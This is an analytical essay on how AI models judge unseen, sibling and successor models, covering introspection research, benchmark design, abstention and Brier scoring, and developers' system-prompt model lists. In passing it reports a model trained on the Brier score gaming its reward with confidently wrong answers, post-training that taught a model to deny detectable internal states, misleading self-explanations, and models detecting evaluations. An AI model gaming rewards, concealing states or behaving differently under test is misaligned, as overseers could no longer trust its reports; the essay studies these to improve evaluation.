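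The two estimates probably also draw on different evidence. A model's training text contains many scores from older models, which would lower its estimate of its rank. On a particular task, the model may see a plausible solution at once, but the details that will make that solution fail are harder to foresee.

Blandfort and Pawar's results on factual knowledge fit this explanation. Models underestimated their accuracy by 8 points on average when they saw only a description of the test, but overestimated it by 7 when they saw the actual questions. The same models made both errors, so a difference between older and newer models can't be the whole explanation.

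But it could still play a part. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year older than Fable 5.2. Asking Fable 5.2 both for its rank and for its chances of success on a set of hard tasks would show whether it still makes both errors.

### The best evidence for introspection

The strongest recent evidence that models know something special about themselves comes from their explanations of individual decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Another model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculated how much of the possible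 improvement the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%.

The researchers then replaced the model's explanation with one from another model that had made the same decision. These explanations helped the predictor less, even when the other model was stronger. The swap is a good test because a general theory of how AI assistants decide should have been just as available to the stronger model.

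But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all the predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage, this time in models without special training. The models had to predict a word in their own upcoming answer, predict which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which version of a question had produced an answer, and write clues that a fresh copy of themselves could solve. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks, and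 a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the tasks are short and narrow, and the comparison doesn't rule out that a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself.

A third kind of evidence concerns a model's internal state at a particular moment. Lindsey found that Claude models, especially Opus 4 and 4.1, could sometimes detect when researchers had artificially added a concept such as "bread" to their internal activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this ability in open-weight models. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported an added concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it made no false reports, but in one setting it detected only 10.8% of the added concepts. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with refusals, it detected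 63.8%, with false reports in 7.3% of cases. Post-training seems to have taught the model to deny having such states even when it could detect them.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows introspection. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, and nobody tampered with its internal activity. Four models often reported tampering in this case too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. These weren't the Claude models that Lindsey tested, which outsiders can't examine in this way.

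Even if all these abilities are real, they don't conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's results. A model that is about to answer "Fuji", or has just diagnosed a patient, has something relevant in its current computation that could affect its report. How often it would lie across a hundred conversations depends on how its weights would respond to each one, so no single computation contains comparable information for it to report. The evidence for these abilities doesn't cover such forecasts, which a model would need in order to say how a sibling behaves.

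### Would the advantage extend to a sibling?

If a model has some access to its own workings, a close sibling may share that access. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe patterns in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, such as one that responds to the names of cities. A judge scored how well the descriptions matched existing ones.

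Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing itself. Two close relatives described it just as well: the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from another developer, scored 70.3. On a harder test with complete internal states, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, its two relatives scored 49.3 and 46.9, and Qwen scored 21.1. The advantage therefore seems to depend on how similar a model is to the one it describes, as the critics of Binder and colleagues argued.

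But being from the same family wasn't enough. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1 on the first test, depending on how well the researchers translated the smaller model's internal activity into a form it could use. An Opus and a Haiku may likewise be too different for one to have much insight into the other, even though Anthropic made both.

Any advantage that Fable 5.2 has in predicting its own short answers should extend to Mythos 5.2, which shares its weights. But Li, Guo and colleagues fed one model's internal activity into another in their experiments, and Fable doesn't receive Mythos's internal activity in an ordinary conversation. If a user asks how often Mythos lies under pressure, Fable can only make the same kind of forecast it would make about itself, and the resemblance between the two models doesn't make that forecast more accurate.

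## How can claims about unseen models be tested?

Anthropic could check Fable's forecast of how often Mythos lies by running Mythos and counting the lies. Claims that another model exists, came out on a certain date or costs a certain amount are even easier to check. As of early December 2026, no public benchmark seems to score what models say about unseen models. But researchers have built tests of several related skills, and a good test could borrow most of its parts from them.

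### The Situational Awareness Dataset and its successors

In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), an early attempt to measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The UK government's library of AI evaluations lists SAD as having 7 categories, 16 tasks and over 12,000 questions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes SAD as requiring models to report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing, identify where they are deployed, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. A shorter version, SAD-mini, has five multiple-choice tasks, one of them on facts about language models.

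TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists SAD scores of 67% for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Part of this rise may not reflect better self-knowledge. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reports that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and warns that models can memorise public test questions. SAD's questions are mostly about the model being tested, so even a perfect score would reveal little about how that model would answer a question about its successor.

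Later benchmarks have expanded on separate parts of SAD. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell they are being evaluated, and the Self-Execution Benchmark tests whether they can anticipate their own output. Researchers built the tests of training cutoffs and invented names for other purposes, but these tests cover two more skills a model needs when asked about an unseen model.

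In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) came closest to testing claims about other models. They were competing in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, where programs predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right.

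For systems released before its training cutoff, Opus 5.5's estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences in accuracy between systems on seven benchmarks. On a larger set, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each picked the better of two systems 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer one. Nearly all of this knowledge came from the systems' names. Opus 5.5 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly with only the names and sample questions, and 82.0% with the full descriptions.

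For systems released after the cutoff, Opus 5.5's lead over the newest-first rule fell from 16 percentage points to 8. The remaining lead came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's. Within either group, Opus 5.5 did no better than the rule. So it seems to have judged unseen systems by their developers' reputations, which happened to help here. GPT-4.1, an older model, went from 21 points ahead of the rule to 4 points behind.

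Shan and colleagues also tried a statistical formula that used only names, developers and release dates. Its accuracy fell by about as much as Opus 5.5's, so the newer systems were probably harder to rank regardless of what Opus 5.5 knew about them. Tests of claims about unseen models need simple baselines like this one, because otherwise a model may get credit for knowledge that anyone could infer from a version number. The most accurate way to rank the newer systems was by their published scores on other benchmarks, which put 83% of pairs in the right order, so a model has good reason to look up such scores when it can.

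### Four classes of question

A full test should include questions about real models from before the training cutoff, real models from after it, invented models, and siblings that share weights. The examples below are for Opus 5 with no web access and no list of models in its prompt. Its training text ends in May 2026.

| Class | Example question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real, before the cutoff | When did Anthropic release Opus 4.5? | November 2025 |
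| Real, after the cutoff | When did Anthropic release Opus 5.5? | It doesn't know of this model. If the model exists, it probably came out after May 2026. |
| Invented | When did Anthropic release Opus 5.1? | The same answer as for Opus 5.5 |
| Siblings on the same weights | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share weights but have different safeguards. How would they compare on a maths test, and on questions about hacking? | About the same on maths. Fable would probably help less with hacking. |

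Opus 5 should give the same answer about Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.1 because it cannot tell which one is real. If graders required it to say that one exists and the other doesn't, they would be rewarding luck. They can fairly expect a denial only for a product that the model would have read about if it were real, such as an "Opus 3.7" from 2024.

The sibling question includes the fact that the models share weights, because it tests what the model infers from that fact. A good answer draws conclusions from it about the sibling's ability but not about its safeguards. If the question is how often Mythos lies, the tester should also ask the same question about AI models in general, to see whether the model is just repeating a stock description.

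A model that always says "I don't know" would answer the questions about Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.1 acceptably but be useless. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) addresses this problem in a programming benchmark. Many of its tasks call for code that uses something nonexistent, such as an invented software package. Another 91 tasks are controls, which change as little as possible in these requests to make them achievable, for example by naming a real package that does the same job. A model that refuses everything loses marks on the controls. A test about AI models could similarly change one digit between questions, using "Opus 4.5" in one and "Opus 4.4" in the other.

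Some questions about unseen models also have answers that a model can infer from the information it has, and abstaining on them is a failure. Opus 5 has never read about Opus 5.5, but it should still be able to say that Opus 5.5 is probably better at programming than Opus 4.5.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

If a test counts only right answers, guessing always pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend telling the model how the test will score errors. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t, and the model should answer only if it is more than that confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

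penalty = t / (1 − t)

Suppose a model has a chance p of being right. Answering then scores p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher. The best strategy is therefore to answer when confidence is above the threshold t and abstain when it is below.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) misprints it as 2.) Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question, gets 40 right, and scores 40 − 180 = −140. Model B answers only 30, gets 27 right, and scores 27 − 9 = 18. Model A has higher plain accuracy, 40% to 27%, but anyone relying on its answers would be wrong 60% of the time.

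The result depends on the threshold, as the same sets of answers show:

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −20 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −140 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −500 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, Model B does no better than a model that never answers, because exactly 90% of its answers are right. In a real test, each model would be told the threshold and could answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a 2026 paper on using this rule as a training reward, describes how hard it is to train one model to follow every threshold, so a tester should try several thresholds.

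Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty for errors changes which methods look good. Four models first answered 4,326 factual questions normally. As a precaution against errors, each model then had to answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt explained a scoring system equivalent to losing one point per error, the precaution raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution, even though it makes the model more reliable.

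With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models, which were among the leading models of late 2025, scored below zero without the precaution. A program that answered "I don't know" all 4,326 times would have scored higher. The total score in a test of claims about unseen models could therefore rank a useless model first. Deducting marks for abstaining on questions about older models might discourage constant abstention, but it would also lead the tested model to guess about newer models, because it can't always tell which class a question belongs to.

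It is better to leave the score for abstaining at zero and publish the results for each class. A model that always abstains would then score zero on questions about Opus 4.5, where a good model should earn nearly full marks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how often a model abstains on each type of problem, alongside its accuracy.

The abstention rate on its own is also misleading. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems, close to the 81.8% that it could solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, so only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had tried to solve every problem.

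A tester can find out whether a model abstained on the right questions by asking for its best guesses afterwards, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. Suppose Model B guesses on the 70 questions it skipped. If it gets only 7 right, it was right to skip them, but if it gets 60 right, it was much too cautious, since answering them would have earned another 60 − 30 = 30 points. The tester has to wait until the model has finished the first round before asking for guesses, so that the request doesn't affect its decisions to abstain.

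### Scoring probabilities

For a question such as whether Opus 5 has a successor yet, a probability is more useful than a yes, a no or an abstention. The Brier score measures how good a probability was:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. AIMS uses this score in its competition. It notes that a perfect forecaster gets 0 and that always answering 50% gives 0.25.

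The Brier score rewards honesty. If p is the probability a model states and q is the true chance, the model's average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a successor exists. A forecast of 80% will average 0.16, while forecasts of 100% and 60% will both average 0.20, because the score penalizes exaggeration and excessive caution equally when they miss by the same amount.

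The questions need to include cases where the answer is no. If every question concerned a model that already had a successor, always answering 100% would get a perfect score. One solution is to state different dates in the prompt. Opus 5 had no successor in its own line on August 1, 2026, but it did on November 1. The formula based on gaps between Anthropic's releases puts the chance of a successor at 13% and 83% for these dates, which gives Brier scores of about 0.02 and 0.03. Those scores are a demanding baseline, although the formula has the advantage of using Opus 5's release date. The questions also need to cover many developers and model lines, because twenty questions about the same launch on different dates are not twenty independent tests.

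A model can get a good Brier score with wrong answers if it also chooses the answers it rates. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained with the Brier score as its reward reached an almost perfect 0.0047, but only 0.55% of its answers were correct, compared with 31% before training. It had presumably learned to give wrong answers and rate them as almost certainly wrong. Testers should therefore also report accuracy for open questions, such as what Opus 5.5 costs.

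### Hidden information and uncertain cutoffs

A hidden system prompt can contain the answers, so a tester should use the API and check the input token count, as the August identity sweep did. Even an ordinary default prompt might affect the results. Opus 5.5's lead over the newest-first rule fell from 14 points before the cutoff to 10 after it with the default prompt, and from 16 to 8 with a short neutral prompt. The difference may be noise, but a default prompt that mentions newer models could make a model seem better informed than it is.

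Web search can also hide a model's ignorance. Jung and Gonen noticed that the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before answering, and that finding nothing helps them recognise an invented name. Testing models with search is worthwhile because many people use them that way, but it doesn't show how they handle invented names without it.

The tester also has to decide which models count as unseen, which is difficult because published, self-reported and measured cutoffs often disagree, as Pęzik and colleagues found. A simple precaution is to leave models released in the six months before the published cutoff out of the test. For Opus 5, this would exclude models released from December 2025 to May 2026, which its training text may barely cover.

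Launches after a model's cutoff can also cause trouble in a test, because the training data may include previews or leaks. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that most models were no worse at checking claims made after their cutoff than earlier ones, and suggests as one possible reason that a new claim can be about an old event. Similarly, a model with a May cutoff might know a good deal about a product announced in April and released in July.

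*Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models estimate how often various AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, using descriptions and other agents' results. To check whether the models were just remembering published figures, it also asked for each agent's success rate without that information. GPT-5.1's average error rose from 4.5 percentage points to 18.9, and Opus 4.1's from 4.9 to 13.4, so memory alone couldn't explain the good estimates. A tester could likewise ask Opus 5 for everything it knows about a supposedly unseen model. If Opus 5 gives several correct details that it couldn't have guessed, it has already seen information about that model.

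### Answers that go out of date

The right answer to "What is the newest Opus?" changed on September 22, 2026, so each test prompt should state a date. Invented names can also be real already or become real later, as "Opus 5.1" would if Anthropic released a model with that name. When Jung and Gonen searched the web for some of their invented terms and names, they found that 4.6% existed, though leaving these out didn't change their findings. The risk is probably higher for AI models, because developers choose from a small stock of names and numbers.

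A public test also stops working for later models once its questions and answers enter their training text, because that text then covers the models the test treats as unseen. The tester therefore has to keep replacing the questions, or write a program that generates them from a dated list of releases.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives another reason to repeat a test over time. It groups models by half-year of release and predicts each group's ability using only the group before it. The most accurate method had another model compare how two models had solved the same easy problems. It worked well for models from late 2025 and early 2026, but it underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. A model could likewise seem good at judging its successors while progress is steady, then fail when a new kind of model appears.

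### Leading questions, rewordings and grading errors

Models make things up more often when a question assumes that a product exists. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B failed to abstain 4% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented term existed, but 73% of the time when they asked about a place connected with it. A test that used only questions about whether a term existed would have rated this model as one of the most reliable.

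Questions can also lead a model towards denial, as in "Opus 5.5 isn't real, is it?" The tester should ask about each real and invented model in neutral wording, in wording that assumes it exists, and in wording that assumes it doesn't. If the answers to these versions conflict, the wording is influencing them. A model's answers can vary even between neutral wordings, as OLMo2-1B's did when researchers asked it for the current year, so each version needs several wordings and several attempts. The tester should average the score for a question over all of them, because choosing the best wording afterwards would inflate it.

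Some contradictions are errors regardless of which models exist. If Opus 5 gives a 30% chance that any newer Opus exists and a 60% chance that Opus 5.1 exists, at least one number must be wrong, because Opus 5.1 would be a newer Opus. Checking for these contradictions doesn't require an answer key, so the tests don't go out of date.

A tester with thousands of free-form answers will probably need another model to grade them. Jung and Gonen compared their grading model with four people on 120 answers and found that it agreed with the other graders at least as well as any one person did. But the model only had to decide whether an answer was an abstention. Judging whether an answer's details are true is harder, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that model graders sometimes accept wrong answers.

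A grader may also lack information about the model in question, so it could mark a correct release date for Opus 5.5 as an invention. It therefore needs the dated answer key, and people should check a sample of its decisions in each class, looking especially for answers about the wrong model. Jung and Gonen observed models silently replacing an invented term with a similar real one. Similarly, a reply that gives Opus 5's price when the question was about Opus 5.1 could easily be marked correct.

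## What should developers tell their models about other models?

Testers leave out the system prompt because it may contain the answers to their questions. In ordinary use, developers include this information on purpose because a model without it often gets even its own version wrong. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts from its apps, so anyone can check what it has told a model about newer and parallel models, and how soon after their release.

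### Opus 5's list of models

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French edition of its prompt page, shows that Opus 5's prompt at launch on July 24, 2026 listed the most recent public models as Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. By November 9, Anthropic had changed the list to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Four of those five came out after Opus 5, so Opus 5 can now read its successor's name in the prompt instead of inferring that it probably has one.

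Anthropic made the November change on the day it released Fable 5.2, but the previous change came late. The page has no version between July 24 and October 30, although Fable 5.1 came out around September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. So the list was missing at least one newer model for about 59 of the 108 days from July 24 to November 9. For 38 of those days it was missing Opus 5.5, which gave Opus 5 good reason to call itself, wrongly, the latest Opus.

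The prompt does include a warning that Opus 5's product knowledge ends with this section and that details may have changed. But the list's date appears only in a heading on the web page, outside the text the model reads. If the prompt included that date, Opus 5 could compare it with today's date, which a program adds to every conversation. At Anthropic's recent pace of a launch every 25 days, the list is more likely than not to be missing something after about 17 days.

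A program could also fill in the list, using Anthropic's Models API. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the placeholder for the date comes near the end of Fable 5.1's prompt, which makes sense for caching. A company can process the opening text that many conversations share once and reuse that work, but only up to the first difference. A date therefore belongs near the end, while a list that changes every few weeks could stay near the beginning with almost no extra computation.

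The list is also short on detail, giving only each model's name and the code that programmers use to request it. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic places the Mythos tier above Opus and explains how Fable and Mythos are related, but nothing in the prompt compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. Anthropic tells Claude to answer questions about prices by saying that it doesn't know and giving the address of the support site. Opus 5 can therefore confirm that Opus 5.5 exists, but unless it searches the web, it can only guess that the newer model is better and can't know that it is cheaper.

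Anthropic has a general rule for claims about events after the training cutoff. Opus 5 should answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from today, and should neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't check. This is the right way to respond to a question about "Opus 5.1". But a model that applied the rule too strictly might also refuse to say that newer models probably exist, which a well-informed person from May would expect. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added that the model should say when it can't verify a name or figure, and shouldn't guess without a real basis.

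Many users of Opus 5 never get this prompt. According to Anthropic, the updates don't apply to the API, and it uses the published version in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on get other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that weren't in its published prompt. When asked, the model attributed them to extra blocks of text for particular features. The 59-day delay therefore applies to the published version, and some users may have had a newer list.

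### The notice about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

All three published versions of Opus 5's prompt contain the same notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The notice gives the dates of the launch, suspension and restoration, and adds that the US Department of Commerce lifted its export controls on June 30. Anthropic explains that these events came after Opus 5's training data, so the model "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic tells Opus 5 to confirm the events matter-of-factly and describe the export controls fairly, without offering its own opinion. Because things may have changed since, Opus 5 should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise refer users to Anthropic's site.

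Willison (2026) interprets the notice as a way to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. That seems right, because a model that has never read about the events would find it hard to believe that a government order took a company's best model off the market within three days of launch. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery over a much less surprising claim. Anthropic explains why the events are missing from Opus 5's memory, which removes the main reason to doubt them. It also links to its public statement, so users don't have to rely on Opus 5's word.

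The notice would also suit the list of models, which has only the general warning at the end of the section. The notice identifies its source, states that it may be out of date, and gives the model a way to check.

Developers should check a model's training cutoff before reusing such a notice. Fable 5.1's training data runs up to June 2026, so it may cover the suspension on June 12 but not the restoration on July 1. Telling the model that both events came after its training data would be partly false. Anthropic left the notice out of Fable 5.1's September prompt, but that prompt does at least make clear that a Fable model is available again.

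### When another model answers

Anthropic also tells Opus 5 in its prompt that a user may have selected Fable but got Opus 5 because of Fable's safeguards. The prompt includes a passage from Anthropic's launch post, which Opus 5 can quote or use as background. The prompt doesn't show whether the safeguards redirected the current question, so Opus 5 can't honestly tell a user that they did.

The passage has become outdated. In November, five months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was still describing the situation as very recent. The quotation, which already contained the wrong model's name, still described Opus 5 as the "next-most-capable model", although the same prompt listed Opus 5.5. If a user asks why Fable passed the question to Opus 5, Opus 5 may repeat that it is second only to Fable. A plain sentence explaining that Fable's safeguards send some questions to Opus 5 would have needed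 much less updating than an edited quotation.

OpenAI has the same problem in ChatGPT. In October 2025, it began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active when they asked. In March 2026, it retired GPT-5.1 and moved existing conversations to newer models. A newer model continuing one of these conversations would see GPT-5.1's replies where it would expect its own.

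Anthropic tells Opus 5, in one sentence, that people can switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier messages that give another name or cutoff may still be accurate. Without that sentence, Opus 5 might apologise for those messages as if they were mistakes, or adopt the other model's name.

### OpenAI's rules on identity and old information

OpenAI also publishes general rules for its models. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls them a "formal framework for model behavior". The rules describe intended behavior, so a model may not always follow them.

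OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) makes honesty the default but lets developers override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know, so it instructs Fred to say it doesn't know or to deflect the question. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI adds that companies that use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, so it leaves the responsibility with them.

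Businesses sometimes have good reasons to keep a supplier secret, but the approved reply is still false. Refusing to discuss the subject would have kept the secret without a lie. The rule also makes identity claims less useful to other models. If Fred says it isn't sure what it runs on, another model can't tell whether Fred is actually unsure or following a company's instruction.

OpenAI's rules on old information are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI lists the knowledge cutoff among the causes of uncertainty, suggests phrases such as "If my information is up to date", and prefers that the model search rather than guess. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the model violates the rules if it presents the 2022 census figure as current. The model should express its uncertainty in words unless someone asks for numbers. A GPT model that estimates a 90% chance that it has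 a successor should therefore tell most users that there is very probably a newer model, then look it up.

The rules also change between models. OpenAI wants each model to follow the edition it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. But in another example, the assistant searches the web and quotes the May 2024 edition to explain a policy to a user. A model can evidently use other editions as information about OpenAI's plans, as long as it doesn't follow them as instructions.

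An August 18, 2026 update added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits," and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question about the release date of "Opus 5.1" relies on such a premise.

### Inserting the date

Anthropic's apps supply today's date, but developers who use its API have to add it themselves. OpenAI inserts the date into API requests itself. Willison (2025) showed this in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* by sending GPT-5 "current date" on August 15, 2025, and getting the correct date back. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French. In the forum thread *TO OPENAI*, a developer reported that the inserted message also contained a knowledge cutoff and instructions to avoid heavy formatting.

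OpenAI had been adding text to requests since at least GPT-4o mini. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI staff member explained that the model needed extra prompting to do well on recent events. OpenAI could either add the text itself or hope every developer would read the documentation and add it. The staff member admitted OpenAI should have documented the change.

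A model that knows the date can avoid Gemini 3's mistake and estimate how likely it is to have a successor, but most developers probably wouldn't think to tell it the date.

But some developers need a different date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, from February 2026, describes a developer testing a scheduling program with search results saved on a particular day. Every run had to use that day's date for the results to be comparable. The developer told four models to act as if it were February 6, then asked for the date. GPT-5.2 and two preview versions of Google's Gemini 3 answered February 6. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, explaining that OpenAI's message conflicted with the developer's and that it had followed OpenAI's.

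GPT-5 mini was arguably obeying the rules, since OpenAI ranks system instructions above developer instructions, but GPT-5.2's answer was more useful. One answer per model doesn't show how reliably any of them behaves this way. A model that sees two conflicting dates may also realise it is in a test, which could change its behaviour.

The developer asked OpenAI for a way to turn the date off or replace it. That seems the best solution, because everyone who doesn't use the option would keep the benefit. OpenAI already does something similar with style. Another developer in the thread quoted a newer inserted message, whose rules on tone and formatting apply only until a developer or user overrides them.

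Inserted information can also be wrong. Users in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* reported that OpenAI's message gave GPT-5.4 a cutoff of June 2024. The model repeated this date and would not reliably state later facts, yet one user got news from it up to June 2025 without a web search. A model given too early a cutoff could deny knowing about a year's worth of other models that it has read about.

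A stated cutoff that is too late causes the opposite error. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that its knowledge is reliable until the end of May 2026. If that knowledge ends months earlier, as Shankar's tests suggest, Opus 5 might wrongly deny that a model released in March exists. A developer should measure the cutoff, for example with dated questions like Shankar's, before putting it in a prompt.

### Comparing the options

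Developers have five main ways to prepare a model for questions about other models.

| Method | Accuracy | Upkeep | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models in the prompt | Exact when new, probably incomplete within weeks | An edit at every launch, or a program that fills it in | Hard in the developer's own apps, easy for a business using the API |
| Link to an official page | As good as the page, but a model without search can't read it | Only the page needs updating | Hard if the address is genuine |
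| Web search | Can find this morning's launch, but also old or false pages | Little | Easy, since anyone can publish a page |
| Training the model to allow for its cutoff | Shows that newer models probably exist, but not which | Once per model | There is no specific claim to forge |
| Silence | Out of date from the day of release | None | A false claim from a user meets no competing information |

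Of these options, only a list of models gives a model without search the name of its successor. However, an outdated list can make the model's answers worse than telling it nothing would. In October, Opus 5 could have inferred from the date alone that it probably had a successor, but it was given an apparently official list from July that showed Opus 5 as the newest Opus. The risk comes from presenting an old list as current, so dating the list would remove most of it.

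Search corrects an old list only if the model recognizes that it needs to search. Even then, search can return an old copy, such as the French page, which has a date at the top but contains only the July prompt. Training a model to expect changes after its cutoff helps with both problems, because it gives the model a reason to look for something newer and to prefer the page with the later date.

Forgery is harder to deal with. OpenAI tells its models to treat quoted text, attached files and web pages as information, not as instructions to follow. A model could follow this rule and still believe a fake announcement that Anthropic has withdrawn Opus 5.5, so it needs to check such claims on the developer's own site.

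The best arrangement for an app would combine most of these methods. A program would insert the current date and a dated list of models into the prompt, with a few words on how each relates to the model reading it. The prompt would also link to further information, and the model would search whenever a user's decision depended on the answer. API customers need a different arrangement because some programs, such as one that translates invoices, have no use for a list of Claude models. Anthropic could publish the same text as an optional paragraph for businesses whose users are likely to ask about other models.

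### "The most intelligent" model

In the September prompt, Anthropic told Fable 5.1 that it was "the most intelligent generally available model". In the prompt's next paragraph, Anthropic made the narrower claim that Fable 5.1 was the most advanced generally available Claude model.

The narrower claim was credible because Anthropic had tested all its own models and had published less flattering comparisons, such as one between Opus 5 and the older Fable 5. But the claim would have been out of date by November 9, when Fable 5.2 came out.

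If the first claim covered other companies' models, it may have been out of date within two days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and it scores slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.1 could still be the better choice for some jobs, but it could not learn from its prompt that a close competitor had appeared.

Suppose a developer tells Opus 5 the same thing about a sibling. Opus 5 should take this as good evidence that the sibling did better overall in the developer's tests when the developer wrote the claim. The claim is weaker evidence of how the sibling compares with rival companies' models, since the developer knows less about them and has a commercial interest in the comparison. It is almost no evidence of whether the sibling lies or exceeds its instructions. When Opus 5 repeats the claim, it should attribute it to the developer and give a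 date if it has one. Stating it as its own finding would suggest that Opus 5 had compared the two models.

A high rank alone is also a poor reason to recommend a model. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing sales for their own sake. In one of its examples, a user with little money wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. A Claude model with a similar user should mention that a Haiku model might be enough, even if another model is more intelligent.

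Telling a model its rank might also change how it behaves, because models repeat what is in their prompts. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which the model declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the request from the example, Fable 5.1 replied in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. A model told that it is the most intelligent will probably tell users so. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts, partly because a prompt could influence Claude's assessment of that prompt.

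A stated rank may also affect the model's work, but this is less clear. In the date experiments, models told a different year could name it and still write as if it were another, which suggests that a stated rank might not affect their work. But when the developer on OpenAI's forum wrote instructions that allowed GPT-5.5 Instant to give up, stronger models began giving up as well. A low rank might make a capable model abandon tasks it could finish, and a high rank might make a weak model too confident. Variengien found that recent models underrate themselves, so an accurate rank could help correct this.

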